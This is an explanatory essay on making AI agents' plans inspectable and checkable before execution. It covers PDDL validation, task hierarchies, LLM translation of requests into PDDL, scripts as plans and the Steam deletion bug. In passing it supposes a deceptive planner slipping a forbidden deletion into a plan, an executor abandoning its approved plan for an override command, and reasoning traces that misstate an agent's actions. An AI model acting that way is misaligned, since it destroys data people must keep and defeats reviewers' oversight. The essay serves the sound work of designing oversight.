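# Making AI plans inspectable before execution

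## What a plan must show before anyone approves it

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for people by taking actions, such as editing files or running laboratory instruments. Many agents write out a plan before they act, so a person can read it and approve it, ask for changes or stop the work while changes are still easy to make. Coding assistants and automated laboratories use versions of this review today, and roboticists have been writing programs that produce plans for decades.

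A planner proposes a plan, a reviewer approves or rejects it, and an executor carries it out if it is approved. One program may be both planner and executor, and the reviewer may be a person or another program. The stated plan is the text, formal description or code that the reviewer sees before execution.

Suppose a company keeps 1,000 backups in cloud storage and tells an agent to "delete old, unused backups". Of these, 300 are over 90 days old, and 12 of those are under legal hold, meaning the company must keep them for a lawsuit or investigation. Assume for now that everyone takes "old, unused" to mean over 90 days old, although the phrase could mean other things. The agent should then delete 288 backups and keep 712.

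### States, actions, plans and policies

A state is one possible situation of the world, described in as much detail as the planner needs. *Planning Algorithms* (LaValle, 2006) gives the position and orientation of a robot as an example. For the company, a state records which backups exist, how old each one is and which are under hold. Even if a state recorded only which backups exist, there would be 2^1000 possible states. LaValle notes that the set of states is usually far too large to write out, so planning programs represent it through rules.

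An action's precondition is what must be true before anyone can take it, and its effect is how it changes the state. Poole and Mackworth, in *Artificial Intelligence, Lecture 6.1*, define a deterministic action as a partial function from states to states. The function is partial because the action is impossible in some states. In symbols, s′ = γ(s, a), where γ takes a state s and an action a and gives the next state s′. The precondition of "Delete backup 417" is that the backup exists and the agent has permission to delete it. The effect is that the backup is gone and everything else is unchanged.

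Legal holds appear nowhere in that description. If the storage system will delete a held backup on request, the absence of a hold becomes a precondition only when somebody adds it to the domain model, which describes the possible states and what each action requires and changes.

A goal is a condition that the final state should meet, for example that no backup over 90 days old remains except those under hold. A plan, in the simplest case, is a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to one that meets the goal. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the executor can distinguish. LaValle treats a policy as a kind of plan, useful when nobody can predict the future states. Because backups keep ageing, a list of 288 names goes out of date, but the rule "each night, delete any backup that is over 90 days old and not under hold" still applies. However, a reviewer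 who approves the rule approves deletions without knowing how many there will be. If the executor cannot read the register of legal holds, it cannot distinguish held from unheld backups, so no policy it follows can treat them differently.

A planner uses a model to predict what actions will do and searches for a combination that reaches the goal, according to *Lecture slides for Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Nau, 2025). The model describes what an action does but not how to do it, so a step like "delete backup 417" doesn't show which command the executor will use or what it will do if the command fails. The prediction can also be wrong. Textbook planning assumes that each action's outcome is certain, that nothing else changes the state, and that the agent knows exactly what state it is in. A later chapter of the slides says that most real environments break these assumptions, and that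 the resulting errors are tolerable if they are infrequent and do little damage. Permanently losing a backup that a court wants to see would do too much damage to be tolerable.

### Things that look like plans

Planning researcher Austin Tate defined a plan in 1999 as a representation of future behaviour, usually a set of actions with constraints on their timing, "for execution by some agent or agents" (quoted in Nau, *Lecture slides for Automated Planning*). AI systems also produce several kinds of text that resemble plans but give a reviewer much less information.

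A goal doesn't specify the agent's actions, so a reviewer who approves "clear out the old backups" has approved every way of doing it. A forecast doesn't specify them either. It describes a future state, so "After tonight, 712 backups will remain" comes true whichever 288 backups the agent deletes.

A reasoning trace, the text a model generates on its way to an action, is harder to tell from a plan because language models often produce the two together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the example of ReAct, a 2023 method in which a model alternates between written reasoning, actions and observations of the results. The written reasoning in that loop may not explain the computation behind an action. An agent's trace might include a sensible paragraph about respecting legal holds while the list of deletions below it contains all twelve held backups. A reviewer should judge the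 list, because anyone can later compare it with what the executor did. There is no such simple way to check an account of why the model chose those actions.

A log records actions already taken. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes an architecture for systems of agents in which the software stores the record of actual execution separately from the proposed plan, so that someone can compare the two. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a workflow with one review before execution and another before the agent reports back. In the first, the agent looks for ambiguities in the plan and must ask the user about any consequential one before it does work that depends on the answer. In the second, it reviews the results whenever it has executed a plan or has passed a threshold of ten tool calls or five minutes of work. Only the first review can prevent the loss of the backups,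 because a log would record the 300 deletions after they had happened.

A plan does not itself grant permission to act. The AOS architecture defines a plan as a bounded, reviewable breakdown of an intention into steps, with their dependencies, their preconditions and rules for what to do when a step fails. The plan becomes executable only when the system attaches separate decisions about policy and authority. The same distinction applies in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that approving a plan is not blanket permission for any method, and that approval also switches the agent into the permission mode named in the option the user chooses. One mode has the user review each edit by hand, while another lets the agent work unattended for a long time, so two people could approve the same plan and give the agent very different amounts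 of control.

### Four questions for the reviewer

Suppose the agent has submitted a plan for the backups. The reviewer wants to know whether she can understand it, whether it is complete, whether anyone can check its claims, and whether execution will match it. A plan can do well on any three of these questions and fail the fourth.

Suppose the plan consists of 288 delete commands. Each names a backup by a 64-character identifier and carries two conditions, one for age and one for legal hold, in the storage system's internal codes. The commands are fully specified, an engineer's script can test every condition against the catalogue, and the executor will run them exactly as written. But the records manager who has to approve the plan cannot tell what the commands do. She can ask the engineer whether the conditions hold, but she has no way to notice a problem that no condition covers, such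 as the deletion of the only copy of last year's payroll.

A plan written in plain language can still be incomplete. Suppose a manager is asked to approve this plan: "Run the delete command on every backup over 90 days old; there are 300." The manager can understand it and confirm the count. But the delete command has one setting that skips backups under hold and another that overrides the hold, and the plan doesn't specify which the executor will use. The first setting would delete 288 backups and the second all 300, and either would follow the plan. A plan is complete to the degree that it settles everything about execution that matters to the reviewer, and this one leaves open what matters most, whether the backups under hold will be deleted. No finite plan settles everything, so the practical test is whether the reviewer cares about the points left open.

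Suppose the planner now lists the 288 backups by readable names, fixes the setting, and adds that the legal department has cleared every one. The plan is clear and complete, and the executor will carry it out faithfully. But the manager can't check the clearance, because the register of holds is confidential and the only evidence is a conversation that nobody recorded. The claim may well be true, in which case the executor will delete the right backups and do no harm. Even so, the manager couldn't tell this plan from one with the same wording that listed a held backup.

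Finally, suppose she has access to the register, confirms all 288 entries and approves the plan. After forty deletions, the storage service starts rejecting requests because they come too fast, and the executor switches to a single bulk command for everything over 90 days old, with the override on. The command deletes the twelve held backups, which she could not have foreseen from the plan. This is a failure of correspondence, the degree to which the executed actions match the stated plan. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), a framework for evaluating agents, separates correspondence from success. An agent scores high on adherence if it follows a flawed plan perfectly, and low if it reaches the correct result by ignoring its plan. An executor that was told to delete all 300 backups and spared the twelve on its own initiative would score low, even though the company would welcome the result.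 The low score is still useful, because a reviewer cannot count on an executor to depart from plans only when doing so is wise.

The four failures differ in how easily the reviewer can notice them. She knows when she does not understand a plan, and she usually knows when she has no means of checking it. She can easily miss an omission, because an incomplete plan can read as clearly as a complete one. She cannot notice a departure from the plan during her review, because it has not happened yet.

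For this reason, some current systems supply more than a list of steps. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI agents that manage computer networks, proposes giving the reviewer a fixed bundle instead of a chat transcript. The bundle contains the proposed change, its preconditions, the required checks, a plan for trying the change on a small part of the network first, the conditions for undoing it, and pointers to the evidence. The fixed format helps reviewers see whether the plan is complete, since an empty slot is easier to spot than a missing sentence, and the pointers help them check it. In the backups example, the most informative slot would be the one for undoing the change, which would be empty if deletion is permanent. The survey adds that the bundle does not guarantee good approval decisions.

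Correspondence requires a check that runs after approval. The laboratory agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) shows its user a card listing the samples it may touch, the objective, the number of injections it may make and the measurement method. Before the card appears, software tests any custom method against the instrument's requirements. The agent can't submit anything to the instrument until the user clicks "Approve". It then works without further sign-off, while software checks each submission against what the user approved. The plan is deliberately incomplete, because the user approves limits and leaves the order of experiments to the agent. A similar check on the company's storage would have let the executor delete any of the 288 but blocked the bulk command.

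Reviewing every action this way would be slow, so developers usually reserve it for some of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that an agent should turn to a human if its estimated probability of success falls below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a set limit. Permanently deleting backups is irreversible, so the agent should turn to a human even when it is confident about which ones are old.

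### Why separating the roles requires inspectable plans

Some proposals for safe AI depend on this kind of review much more than a storage clean-up does. In a 2023 post on what he called the open agency model, Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, argued against picturing advanced AI as a single agent that plans and acts by itself. In that picture, the plans are internal to the agent, "possibly uninterpretable and in effect secret". He proposed dividing the work into separate roles. Generative models are prompted with a goal and produce many different plans, and independent critics help to select one. Other agents carry it out in small steps with budgets and schedules, while separate monitors guide revisions. Very capable models could fill all of these roles. In a later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Drexler keeps the same division and has humans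 choose among the plans, with competing AI systems as their advisers.

These roles communicate through the plan. Critics can compare proposals only if they can read them, and a monitor can detect departures from a plan only if the plan is written down. If the planner's intentions stayed inside a neural network, the roles would be separate in name only. Joe Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) accordingly describes open agency as building more transparent agents out of components that remain black boxes.

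Drexler argues in a footnote that the plans will be readable. He writes that the components that carry out a plan must be able to interpret it as actions, that humans may be able to interpret it too, "with caveats", and that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection. The first point gives little support to the second. A storage system can use a list of 64-character identifiers that a records manager couldn't understand. Rejecting poorly explained plans would exclude that list, but it would let through a clear sentence that leaves the override setting unspecified.

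A commenter on *The open agency model* argued that any sensibly deployed single agent would also write out its plans, so readable plans do not favour Drexler's design. The commenter added that an output plan is not enough in any design, and that researchers should also examine the model's internal activations for evidence that the plan is not deceptive. The first point seems right, and it makes inspectable plans more important because both designs then need them. The second depends on the task. A deceptive planner gains nothing by slipping a held backup into the list if the reviewer compares the list with the register and a gate blocks everything else. But a plan for developing a drug or building a factory may do harm through consequences that no reviewer can look up, so the planner's honesty matters much more there.

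Another commenter argued that choosing among plans tells the system little about what people want. Picking one plan out of N gives it at most log₂ N bits of information, so even a choice among four billion proposals gives it only 32 bits, while a single serious proposal contains kilobytes. The commenter preferred repeated feedback on pairs of plans. The arithmetic is correct if the reviewer only makes a choice. If she also writes back "twelve of these are under legal hold", she tells the system more than her vote does, but she can do that only if she can inspect the plan.

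Applied to AI plans, "structured transparency" here means that the plan's own structure, its separate steps with their preconditions and effects, lets a reviewer see what the executor is going to do. The term already has another meaning. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses it for systems that control who may know what, when, and what they may do with the knowledge. Drexler also uses it in that sense in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, where rival powers reveal particular facts to one another while protecting their secrets.

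The older framework can still help a reviewer. Trask and colleagues describe a "bundling problem", in which a person cannot share one fact without revealing others. For example, a driving licence used to prove someone's age also shows their address. The company's confidential register of legal holds has the same problem. A service that returned only "held" or "not held" for each backup would let the records manager check all 288 entries without learning anything about the lawsuits.

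## Plans in formal planning languages

A manager reading a plan in ordinary language may have to guess what a delete command does to a backup under legal hold. Formal planning languages remove much of this guesswork because a program can check any plan against a written domain model, though the check does not cover anything the model leaves out.

### From STRIPS to PDDL

One of the earliest formal planning languages came with STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. Fikes and Nilsson (1971) presented STRIPS as a program that searches for a sequence of operators leading from an initial description of the world to one in which a goal holds. They had in mind a robot that moves around and rearranges objects. Most planning researchers now call operators actions.

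Nilsson and Fikes (1970) had already explained the format in a technical note with the same title. Each operator has a name with parameters, a precondition, and two lists of effects. The add list contains the facts that become true, and the delete list contains the facts that may stop being true. For "push object u from x to y", the precondition is that the object and the robot are both at x. If a state is a set of true facts, one line is enough to compute the next state:

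γ(s, a) = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a), provided that pre(a) ⊆ s

An action can be applied only if the state contains every fact in its precondition. Applying it removes the facts on its delete list from the state, then adds the facts on its add list.

Nilsson and Fikes assumed that any relation an action's description does not name remains true. An earlier system had needed an explicit statement for everything an action does not affect, for example that objects stay where they are when the robot moves, and it might have to prove this again after every move. The assumption makes descriptions short enough for a person to read, but if a description omits an effect, the plan will show the affected facts as unchanged. Suppose some later backups store only the changes since backup 417, so that nobody can restore them without it. If the description of "delete" omits the effect on those backups, every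 plan that deletes backup 417 will show them as still usable.

PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, made this style of description a standard. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues defined it in *PDDL* (1998) for that year's planning competition, so that researchers could test different planners on the same problems. The language has changed with later competitions. The version for the 2000 competition left out many features that had gone unused in 1998, including safety constraints and hierarchical actions, according to *PDDL papers*, a history of the language on the website of ICAPS, the main planning conference.

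### The backups in PDDL

A PDDL task has two files. The domain file describes the actions, and the problem file gives the objects, the initial state and the goal. For example, the storage system keeps three of the company's backups in a vault that the agent must open first. Backups b417 and b502 are over 90 days old, and b900 is recent.

```
(define (domain backups)
  (:requirements :strips)
  (:predicates (stored ?b) (old ?b) (deleted ?b)
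               (vault-closed) (vault-open))
  (:action open-vault
    :parameters ()
    :precondition (vault-closed)
    :effect (and (vault-open) (not (vault-closed))))
  (:action delete
    :parameters (?b)
    :precondition (and (vault-open) (stored ?b) (old ?b))
    :effect (and (deleted ?b) (not (stored ?b)))))

(define (problem clean-up)
  (:domain backups)
  (:objects b417 b502 b900)
  (:init (vault-closed)
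         (stored b417) (stored b502) (stored b900)
         (old b417) (old b502))
  (:goal (and (deleted b417) (deleted b502) (stored b900))))
```

The symbol `?b` stands for any backup, and an effect that begins with `not` belongs to the delete list. The proposed plan is to open the vault, delete b417 and then delete b502. Anyone can check the plan by hand, one state at a time. The facts `old b417` and `old b502` stay true throughout, so the last column omits them.

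| Step | Facts the step requires | State after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | vault-closed; stored b417, b502, b900 |
| `(open-vault)` | vault-closed | vault-open; stored b417, b502, b900 |
| `(delete b417)` | vault-open, stored b417, old b417 | vault-open; stored b502, b900; deleted b417 |
| `(delete b502)` | vault-open, stored b502, old b502 | vault-open; stored b900; deleted b417, b502 |

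The facts each step requires appear in the row above it, and the last state contains all three facts in the goal. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, a 2026 evaluation of planning agents, gives the standard terms for these two conditions. A plan is executable if every action is applicable in the state where it occurs, and valid if it also ends in a goal state.

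If the planner puts `(delete b417)` before `(open-vault)`, the check fails at the first step because it requires `vault-open`, which isn't in the initial state. A plan that opens the vault and deletes only b417 is executable but not valid, because b502 is still there at the end. A plan that includes deleting b900 fails too, since nothing in the files makes b900 old.

But the plan in the table destroys b502, one of the twelve backups under legal hold. The plan is still valid, and every line of the check was correct, because the domain has no predicate for legal holds.

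The repair is to add a predicate, either `(held ?b)`, which `delete` requires to be false, or `(released ?b)`, which `delete` requires to be true. The choice matters when somebody forgets an entry. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) defines STRIPS planning so that every relevant fact missing from the initial state counts as false. If a clerk forgets to list `(held b502)`, the deletion goes through, whereas if the clerk forgets to list `(released b417)`, the agent keeps a backup it could have deleted. With `released` in the domain, the old plan fails at its last step. No other plan can reach the old goal either, because no action makes b502 released, so somebody has to correct the goal.

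### What a validator checks

Filling in such a table by hand for 288 deletions would be tedious. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) describes a program of the same name that does it automatically, which the organisers of the 2002 planning competition had used to check several thousand plans. VAL can also handle actions that take time. In planning for the Beagle 2 Mars lander, for instance, it checked that the battery charge stayed above a minimum throughout an activity, because a check only at the start and end could miss a drop in between.

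VAL can also give advice on repairing a failed plan. For the plan that deletes b417 too early, the advice would be to make `vault-open` true before that step, but it wouldn't include an action that does so. Howey and colleagues intended the advice for people who write plans by hand, because one false fact in a long precondition is hard to find.

A validator is a program and can have bugs. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found that the validator VAL could confuse two different facts. If an action required `(P OA OB)`, VAL would accept `(P O AOB)`, which differs only in its spacing. They used this bug to construct incorrect plans that VAL reported as valid. The standard competition problems had never exposed it.

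Abdulaziz and Lammich then wrote a validator and proved, in the proof-checking program Isabelle/HOL, that it accepts a plan exactly when the problem is well formed and the plan is valid. A person still has to read the definition of "valid" and agree with it, but it takes about 50 lines in Isabelle, compared with roughly 224 lines of VAL's code. The proof doesn't cover the parser that reads the files. Speed was not much of an obstacle, since the slowest plan took the verified validator about five seconds and VAL 0.6 seconds, and in most domains both needed less than a tenth of a second. A correct validator also accepts the b502 plan, so this verification would not have helped in that case.

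### Why checking a plan is easier than finding one

A validator goes through the plan once, looking up the facts each step requires, and then compares the final state with the goal. The plan for the company's full clean-up has one step that opens the vault, which requires one fact, and 288 deletions, which require three each, so the validator looks up 865 facts.

Finding a plan can be far harder. Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan exists for a STRIPS problem is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has at most two preconditions, both positive, and two effects. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes, and PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class. Computer scientists generally assume that they are harder than NP-complete problems, though Bylander notes that this had not been proved.

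Part of the proof is an algorithm for checking whether a plan exists. With n facts there are at most 2ⁿ states, so the shortest plan has fewer than 2ⁿ steps. To check whether a plan of up to N steps leads from state S₁ to state S₂, the algorithm tries every possible state as the midpoint and runs the same check on each half. Each level halves N, so there are at most about n levels, and the algorithm stores only a few states per level. It therefore needs little memory, but it can take a long time because there may be 2ⁿ midpoints to try at every level.

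This is a worst case. The backup problem is much easier, since the plan is to open the vault and then delete the old backups in any order. Checking a plan takes little computation relative to its length, but some STRIPS problems have only exponentially long plans, so a reviewer would never finish checking one.

For plans of ordinary length, though, checking a plan is easier than finding one, so a reviewer doesn't have to trust the planner's reasoning. *Testing the Planning Claims* takes advantage of this. Its agents read a task description in ordinary English and never see the PDDL behind it. The descriptions keep the exact names of actions and objects, so software can check the agents' plans against the hidden formal version. A company could do the same with a domain model written by its own staff.

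The advantage disappears when the planner makes a claim about all possible plans. Suppose the agent reports that it can't free enough space without deleting last year's payroll. No validator can confirm this, because checking it means searching for a plan that frees the space without that deletion. Claims about the smallest plan have the same problem. Bylander showed that deciding whether a plan with at most k actions exists is also PSPACE-complete in general. It is NP-complete even when each action has one positive precondition and one positive effect, although deciding whether any plan exists is easy in that case. It is therefore much easier for a reviewer to verify that a plan reaches its goal than to verify that it uses the fewest deletions.

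### Task hierarchies and what they add

A PDDL plan is a flat list that shows what the executor will do and in what order, but not which actions belong together. Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning keeps that information. *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* (Behnke, Höller and Biundo, 2015) defines it with two kinds of task. Primitive tasks are ordinary actions with preconditions and effects. Compound tasks are larger jobs that the executor can't carry out directly. For each compound task, the domain lists one or more methods, which replace the task with a set of subtasks. The planner starts from one compound task and applies methods until only actions remain. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2024) gives the example of a journey in which someone has to leave the house before travelling, and can take either the stairs or the lift to get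 out.

HDDL, the Hierarchical Domain Definition Language, extends PDDL with a notation for tasks and methods. In HDDL, the company could give its agent two ways to retire a backup, one for backups that have expired and one for duplicates:

```
(:task retire :parameters (?b))

(:method expired
  :parameters (?b)
  :task (retire ?b)
  :ordered-subtasks (and (check-register ?b) (delete ?b)))

(:method duplicate
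  :parameters (?b ?copy)
  :task (retire ?b)
  :ordered-subtasks (and (compare ?b ?copy) (delete ?b)))
```

Suppose the resulting plan retires b417 and b610. As a flat list it might read: check the register for b417, compare b610 with b611, delete b417, delete b610. The decomposition tree has the same four actions at its ends, along with the tasks and methods they came from:

```
clean-up
├── retire b417   (method: expired)
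│   ├── check-register b417
│   └── delete b417
└── retire b610   (method: duplicate)
    ├── compare b610 b611
    └── delete b610
```

In the flat list the two deletions look alike. An auditor with the tree can see that the plan treats b610 as a duplicate, so nobody will look it up in the register of legal holds. That may be fine, or the court may want that particular copy. She can now ask about it, whereas she would probably have missed it in a list of several hundred actions. She could also review only the upper levels of the tree, if she has some guarantee about what the lower ones may contain. The tree doesn't explain why the planner chose one method over the other.

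The hierarchy also excludes stray actions. If the domain included an action that switches off the storage alerts, a classical planner could add it anywhere in the plan, and VAL would accept the result as long as every precondition and the goal still held. In the HTN setting that Behnke and colleagues study, a plan is a solution only if it is executable and applying methods to the initial task can produce it. Since no method for cleaning up backups contains the alert action, no solution contains it. Behnke and colleagues also describe a variant in which the planner may insert extra actions, so an auditor who relies on this protection should check whether her planner allows that.

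To check the extra condition without the tree, a verifier has to work out which methods could have produced the actions. Behnke and colleagues proved that this is NP-complete, even when the verifier already has the actions in an executable order, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Their proof translates a classic hard problem, choosing a few points in a network so that every link touches one of them, into a question about methods and actions. The difficulty comes from methods that leave the order of their subtasks open, because the steps of many tasks can then mix in one sequence. If every method fixes the order of its subtasks, as the two above do, verification resembles parsing a sentence with a grammar and takes only polynomial time.

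A planner that already has the decomposition tree should therefore give it to the verifier. But not every record of the decomposition is enough, since Behnke and colleagues state that the general problem stays NP-complete whether or not the verifier has information about the decomposition. Their algorithm guesses an executable order, the methods applied at each stage, and a matching between the leaves of the tree and the steps of the plan, then checks each guess in polynomial time. This suggests that supplying all three would be enough, because the verifier would then only have to run the polynomial-time check.

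### Translating requests into PDDL

Few records managers can write PDDL. Many researchers have therefore tried having a language model turn the request into a PDDL problem file, which a conventional planner then solves. The planner's result is reliable only as a solution to the problem in the file, which may not match the request.

Three measures of such a file are easy to confuse. A file parses if a program can read it, so one missing bracket makes it fail. It is solvable if some plan reaches the goal. In the backups domain, a file whose goal is to delete the recent b900 parses but has no solution. A file is correct if it describes the requested task. If the manager asked to keep everything under hold and the file has `(deleted b502)` in its goal, the file is wrong even though it parses, a planner solves it, and VAL accepts the plan.

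*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that measures whether a file is correct separately from whether it parses and is solvable. Its test turns the model's file and a reference file into graphs of objects and facts, adds the facts that each goal implies, and checks whether renaming objects one-to-one can make the graphs identical. It therefore accepts a file that uses different names or leaves out a redundant part of the goal. In the first version of the paper, 87.6% of the files that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote parsed and 82.2% were solvable, but only 35.1% were correct.

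A later version of *Planetarium* reports 94.4% solvable and 24.8% correct for the same model. Zuo and colleagues had added a third domain, in which robots paint floor tiles, to the original two about stacking blocks and carrying balls, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean the model had become worse at the task. They also found that many errors had little to do with the meaning of the request. The models kept adding object types that the domain file didn't have, probably because typed versions of these well-known domains were common in their training data.

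These scores are now badly out of date for the best models, although *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey from August, still quotes them. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on samples of about 60 problems. Each model received the domain file and an English description of the problem, then wrote a problem file. Software checked whether the file parsed, fitted the domain and described a solvable problem, and a second call to a language model, the critic, compared the file with the description. If any check failed, the model had up to two chances to repair the file. The table gives the final results for problems from *Planetarium* when the prompt contained no worked example.

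| Model and test | Parses | Solvable | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Zuo and colleagues, first version | 87.6% | 82.2% | 35.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, Rosa and colleagues | 100% | 65.0% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5, Rosa and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 93.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Rosa and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The repairs explain little of the improvement, since GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were already correct on 93% and 97% of these problems at the first attempt. All 59 of GPT-5.5's completed files passed every automatic check, including the critic, but four described a different problem from the one in the text. Only comparison with a reference file revealed these errors, and a company with a new request has no such file.

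The results are harder to interpret for PDDL 2.1. ICAPS's *PDDL2.1* describes this 2002 extension as adding numbers and actions with durations, so it can express limits on resources. Between 93% and 100% of the files from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 passed the automatic checks, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference. Rosa and colleagues had no test of meaning for these domains, so they could only check whether a file had the same structure as the reference, and a file with a different structure can still describe the right task. On one set of simpler problems, a single worked example raised GPT-5.5's structural matches from 67% to 98%, which suggests that many of its mismatches there were differences of convention. An example helped much less on PDDL 2.1, where they also found real errors, such as missing initial values and missing instructions about what to minimise. The true share of correct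 files is probably well above 25%, but nobody has measured it.

The critic in these experiments was a weak substitute for a reference. Rosa and colleagues compared its verdicts with their own on 24 files from the main experiments, where the critic was GPT-4.1-mini, and the verdicts matched on 13. Nine of the twelve files it accepted were faithful to the description, but so were eight of the twelve it rejected, so its approval was very weak evidence that a file was faithful. A stronger model may do better, though a critic also accepted GPT-5.5's four wrong files.

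Models also translate informal language well. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, had six models translate goals that video game testers had written in their own words. Every model was correct more than 92% of the time, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 96%. Some failures came from ambiguous wording, and others occurred because the domain could not express everything the testers asked for. This test is more realistic than some by Rosa and colleagues, whose AutoPlanBench descriptions came from templates that stated each fact from the reference file separately in English.

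Rosa and colleagues assume that a correct domain file already exists, and *Planetarium* supplies one too. In the backups example, the problem file represented the request faithfully, and the error was in the domain. In newer systems, models write the domain as well. *PDDLCoder* (2026) traces this development from early methods that could produce only the problem file. The output of these newer systems is harder to judge. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* points out that the task is circular, because checking whether a formal description has the right meaning requires another that is already known to be right, and new domains don't have one.

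A person who knows the subject can do part of this work. Rosa and colleagues suggest that future systems explain the generated file to the user and revise it in conversation. For the backups, it would be enough to say that the agent may delete any backup over 90 days old once the vault is open. The records manager could then see, without knowing PDDL, that the rule makes no exception for legal holds.

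## Programs as plans

A PDDL plan lists actions such as `(delete b417)`, which other software turns into commands that the reviewer never sees. If the planner writes a script instead, the computer runs the same text that the reviewer read, and the system can check this just by comparing the file it is about to run with the file she approved. The executor also can't switch to a bulk command after forty deletions unless the script contains that fallback. But the text of a script rarely determines everything that will happen when it runs.

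### How agents came to write programs

In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) had language models write Python programs to control robots. In one example, the request is to move a Coke can a bit to the right. Earlier systems produced a step like "move a bit right", which worked only if the robot already had a skill for that. The program instead reads the gripper's position, adds 0.1 to one coordinate and moves there, so a reviewer can see how far "a bit" is before the arm moves. In simulated tests with unfamiliar instructions and objects, the programs completed 80% of the multi-step tasks, compared with 64% for plans in ordinary language.

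Liang and colleagues describe these plans as interpretable because they are code. But a program could call functions that nobody had written yet, and the system would then ask a model to write them. Someone who read only the top level would have seen a sensible function name but not the code it would run.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, applied the idea to agents in general. In their framework, CodeAct, the agent writes every action in Python. They tested 17 models on 82 tasks that typically required several tools (functions an agent can call, such as a database query). The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with Python and 53.7% with actions written as text. A Python loop can apply a tool to every item in a list, whereas the text format needs a separate action for each item.

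A CodeAct agent runs one piece of code, reads the result and then writes the next piece, so there is no complete program to approve at the start. A person could approve each piece, but without knowing what the agent will write next.

AI companies have since built code-writing into their products, mainly to save time and money. In an example from Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, an agent processes 2,000 tokens (short chunks of text) instead of 150,000 because it loads only the tool descriptions it needs. Cloudflare's *Code Mode* reports that models are better at writing code that calls tools than at calling them directly, perhaps because their training data contained far more real code than tool calls.

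OpenAI recommends against programs for the actions that most need review. Its *Programmatic Tool Calling* advises developers to have the model call tools directly, by default, for anything that writes data or needs approval, so that it stays clear what someone has authorised. An agent following this advice would find the old backups with a program and then request the deletions outside it. Each deletion would be visible, but the company would no longer have a single text that covers all 288.

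Claude Code has a feature that uses the program as the plan. For large jobs, it writes a script, called a workflow, that coordinates many agents. Anthropic describes this as moving the plan into code. In an ordinary session, depending on the permission mode, the user may see a prompt that lists the planned phases and offers the raw script. The prompt never appears when another program runs Claude Code without a person present.

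### The backups as a script

The company's clean-up fits in a few lines of Python:

```python
held = set(register.held_backups())

for b in storage.list_backups():
    if b.age_in_days > 90 and b.id not in held:
        storage.delete(b.id)
```

The first line fetches the list of backups under legal hold. The script then deletes each backup in storage that is over 90 days old and not on the list. The text fixes this order and both conditions. A loop applies the conditions to every backup, so the records manager reads one rule instead of 288 lines. As with the nightly rule, she can't tell from the text how many backups the script will delete.

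Much of the script's behaviour depends on the libraries, the ready-made code behind `register` and `storage`. The call `storage.delete(b.id)` still doesn't show which setting for legal holds applies. The library also determines whether `list_backups()` returns all 1,000 backups or only the first page, and whether a backup's age counts from its creation or its last change. A library update after approval could alter any of this without changing the script.

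The inputs can change too. If the lawyers add a hold between approval and execution, the script will apply it, which a fixed list of names would not. But the script will miss any hold added after its first line has run. If the register lists identifiers in capitals while the storage system uses lower case, no identifiers will match and the script will try to delete all 300.

A program's effects also depend on the environment it runs in. The same script, run with another account's credentials, deletes that account's backups. If the storage service rejects the forty-first request, the script may stop after deleting forty backups and leave the rest untouched. The environment matters even more for robots. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of code-writing models, points out that code is discrete, but physical motion is continuous, partly random, and dependent on calibration and contact. If the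 code specifies a movement of 0.1, a gripper may not move exactly that far.

A script can also call a language model while it runs. Suppose the planner handles the word "unused" by adding a third condition, `ask_model("Is this backup unused?", b)`. The manager can read the question in the script but not the answers, so they would be approving whatever the model decides about each backup. Claude Code's workflows consist largely of such calls. Anthropic blocks the clock and the random-number generator inside the script so that a relaunched run repeats the same calls, but the agents that receive them can still act differently.

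### The Steam bug

In January 2015, users of Steam, Valve's program for buying and playing games, found that its Linux version could delete all their files. Two lines of a shell script were responsible:

```sh
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
# ... hundreds of lines ...
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

In *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues explain how the script went wrong. The first line takes the path the user typed to start the script, removes the file name and tries to enter the folder that remains. If this works, it stores the folder's full path in the variable `STEAMROOT`. The last line deletes everything in that folder. For a script at `/opt/steam/update.sh`, it deletes the contents of `/opt/steam`, as intended.

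Suppose someone starts the script by its bare name, `update.sh`. The path contains no folder, so the script tries to enter its own file as if it were a folder, and fails. The variable stays empty, and the last line becomes `rm -rf "/"*`, which deletes everything the user has permission to delete, starting from the top of the file system.

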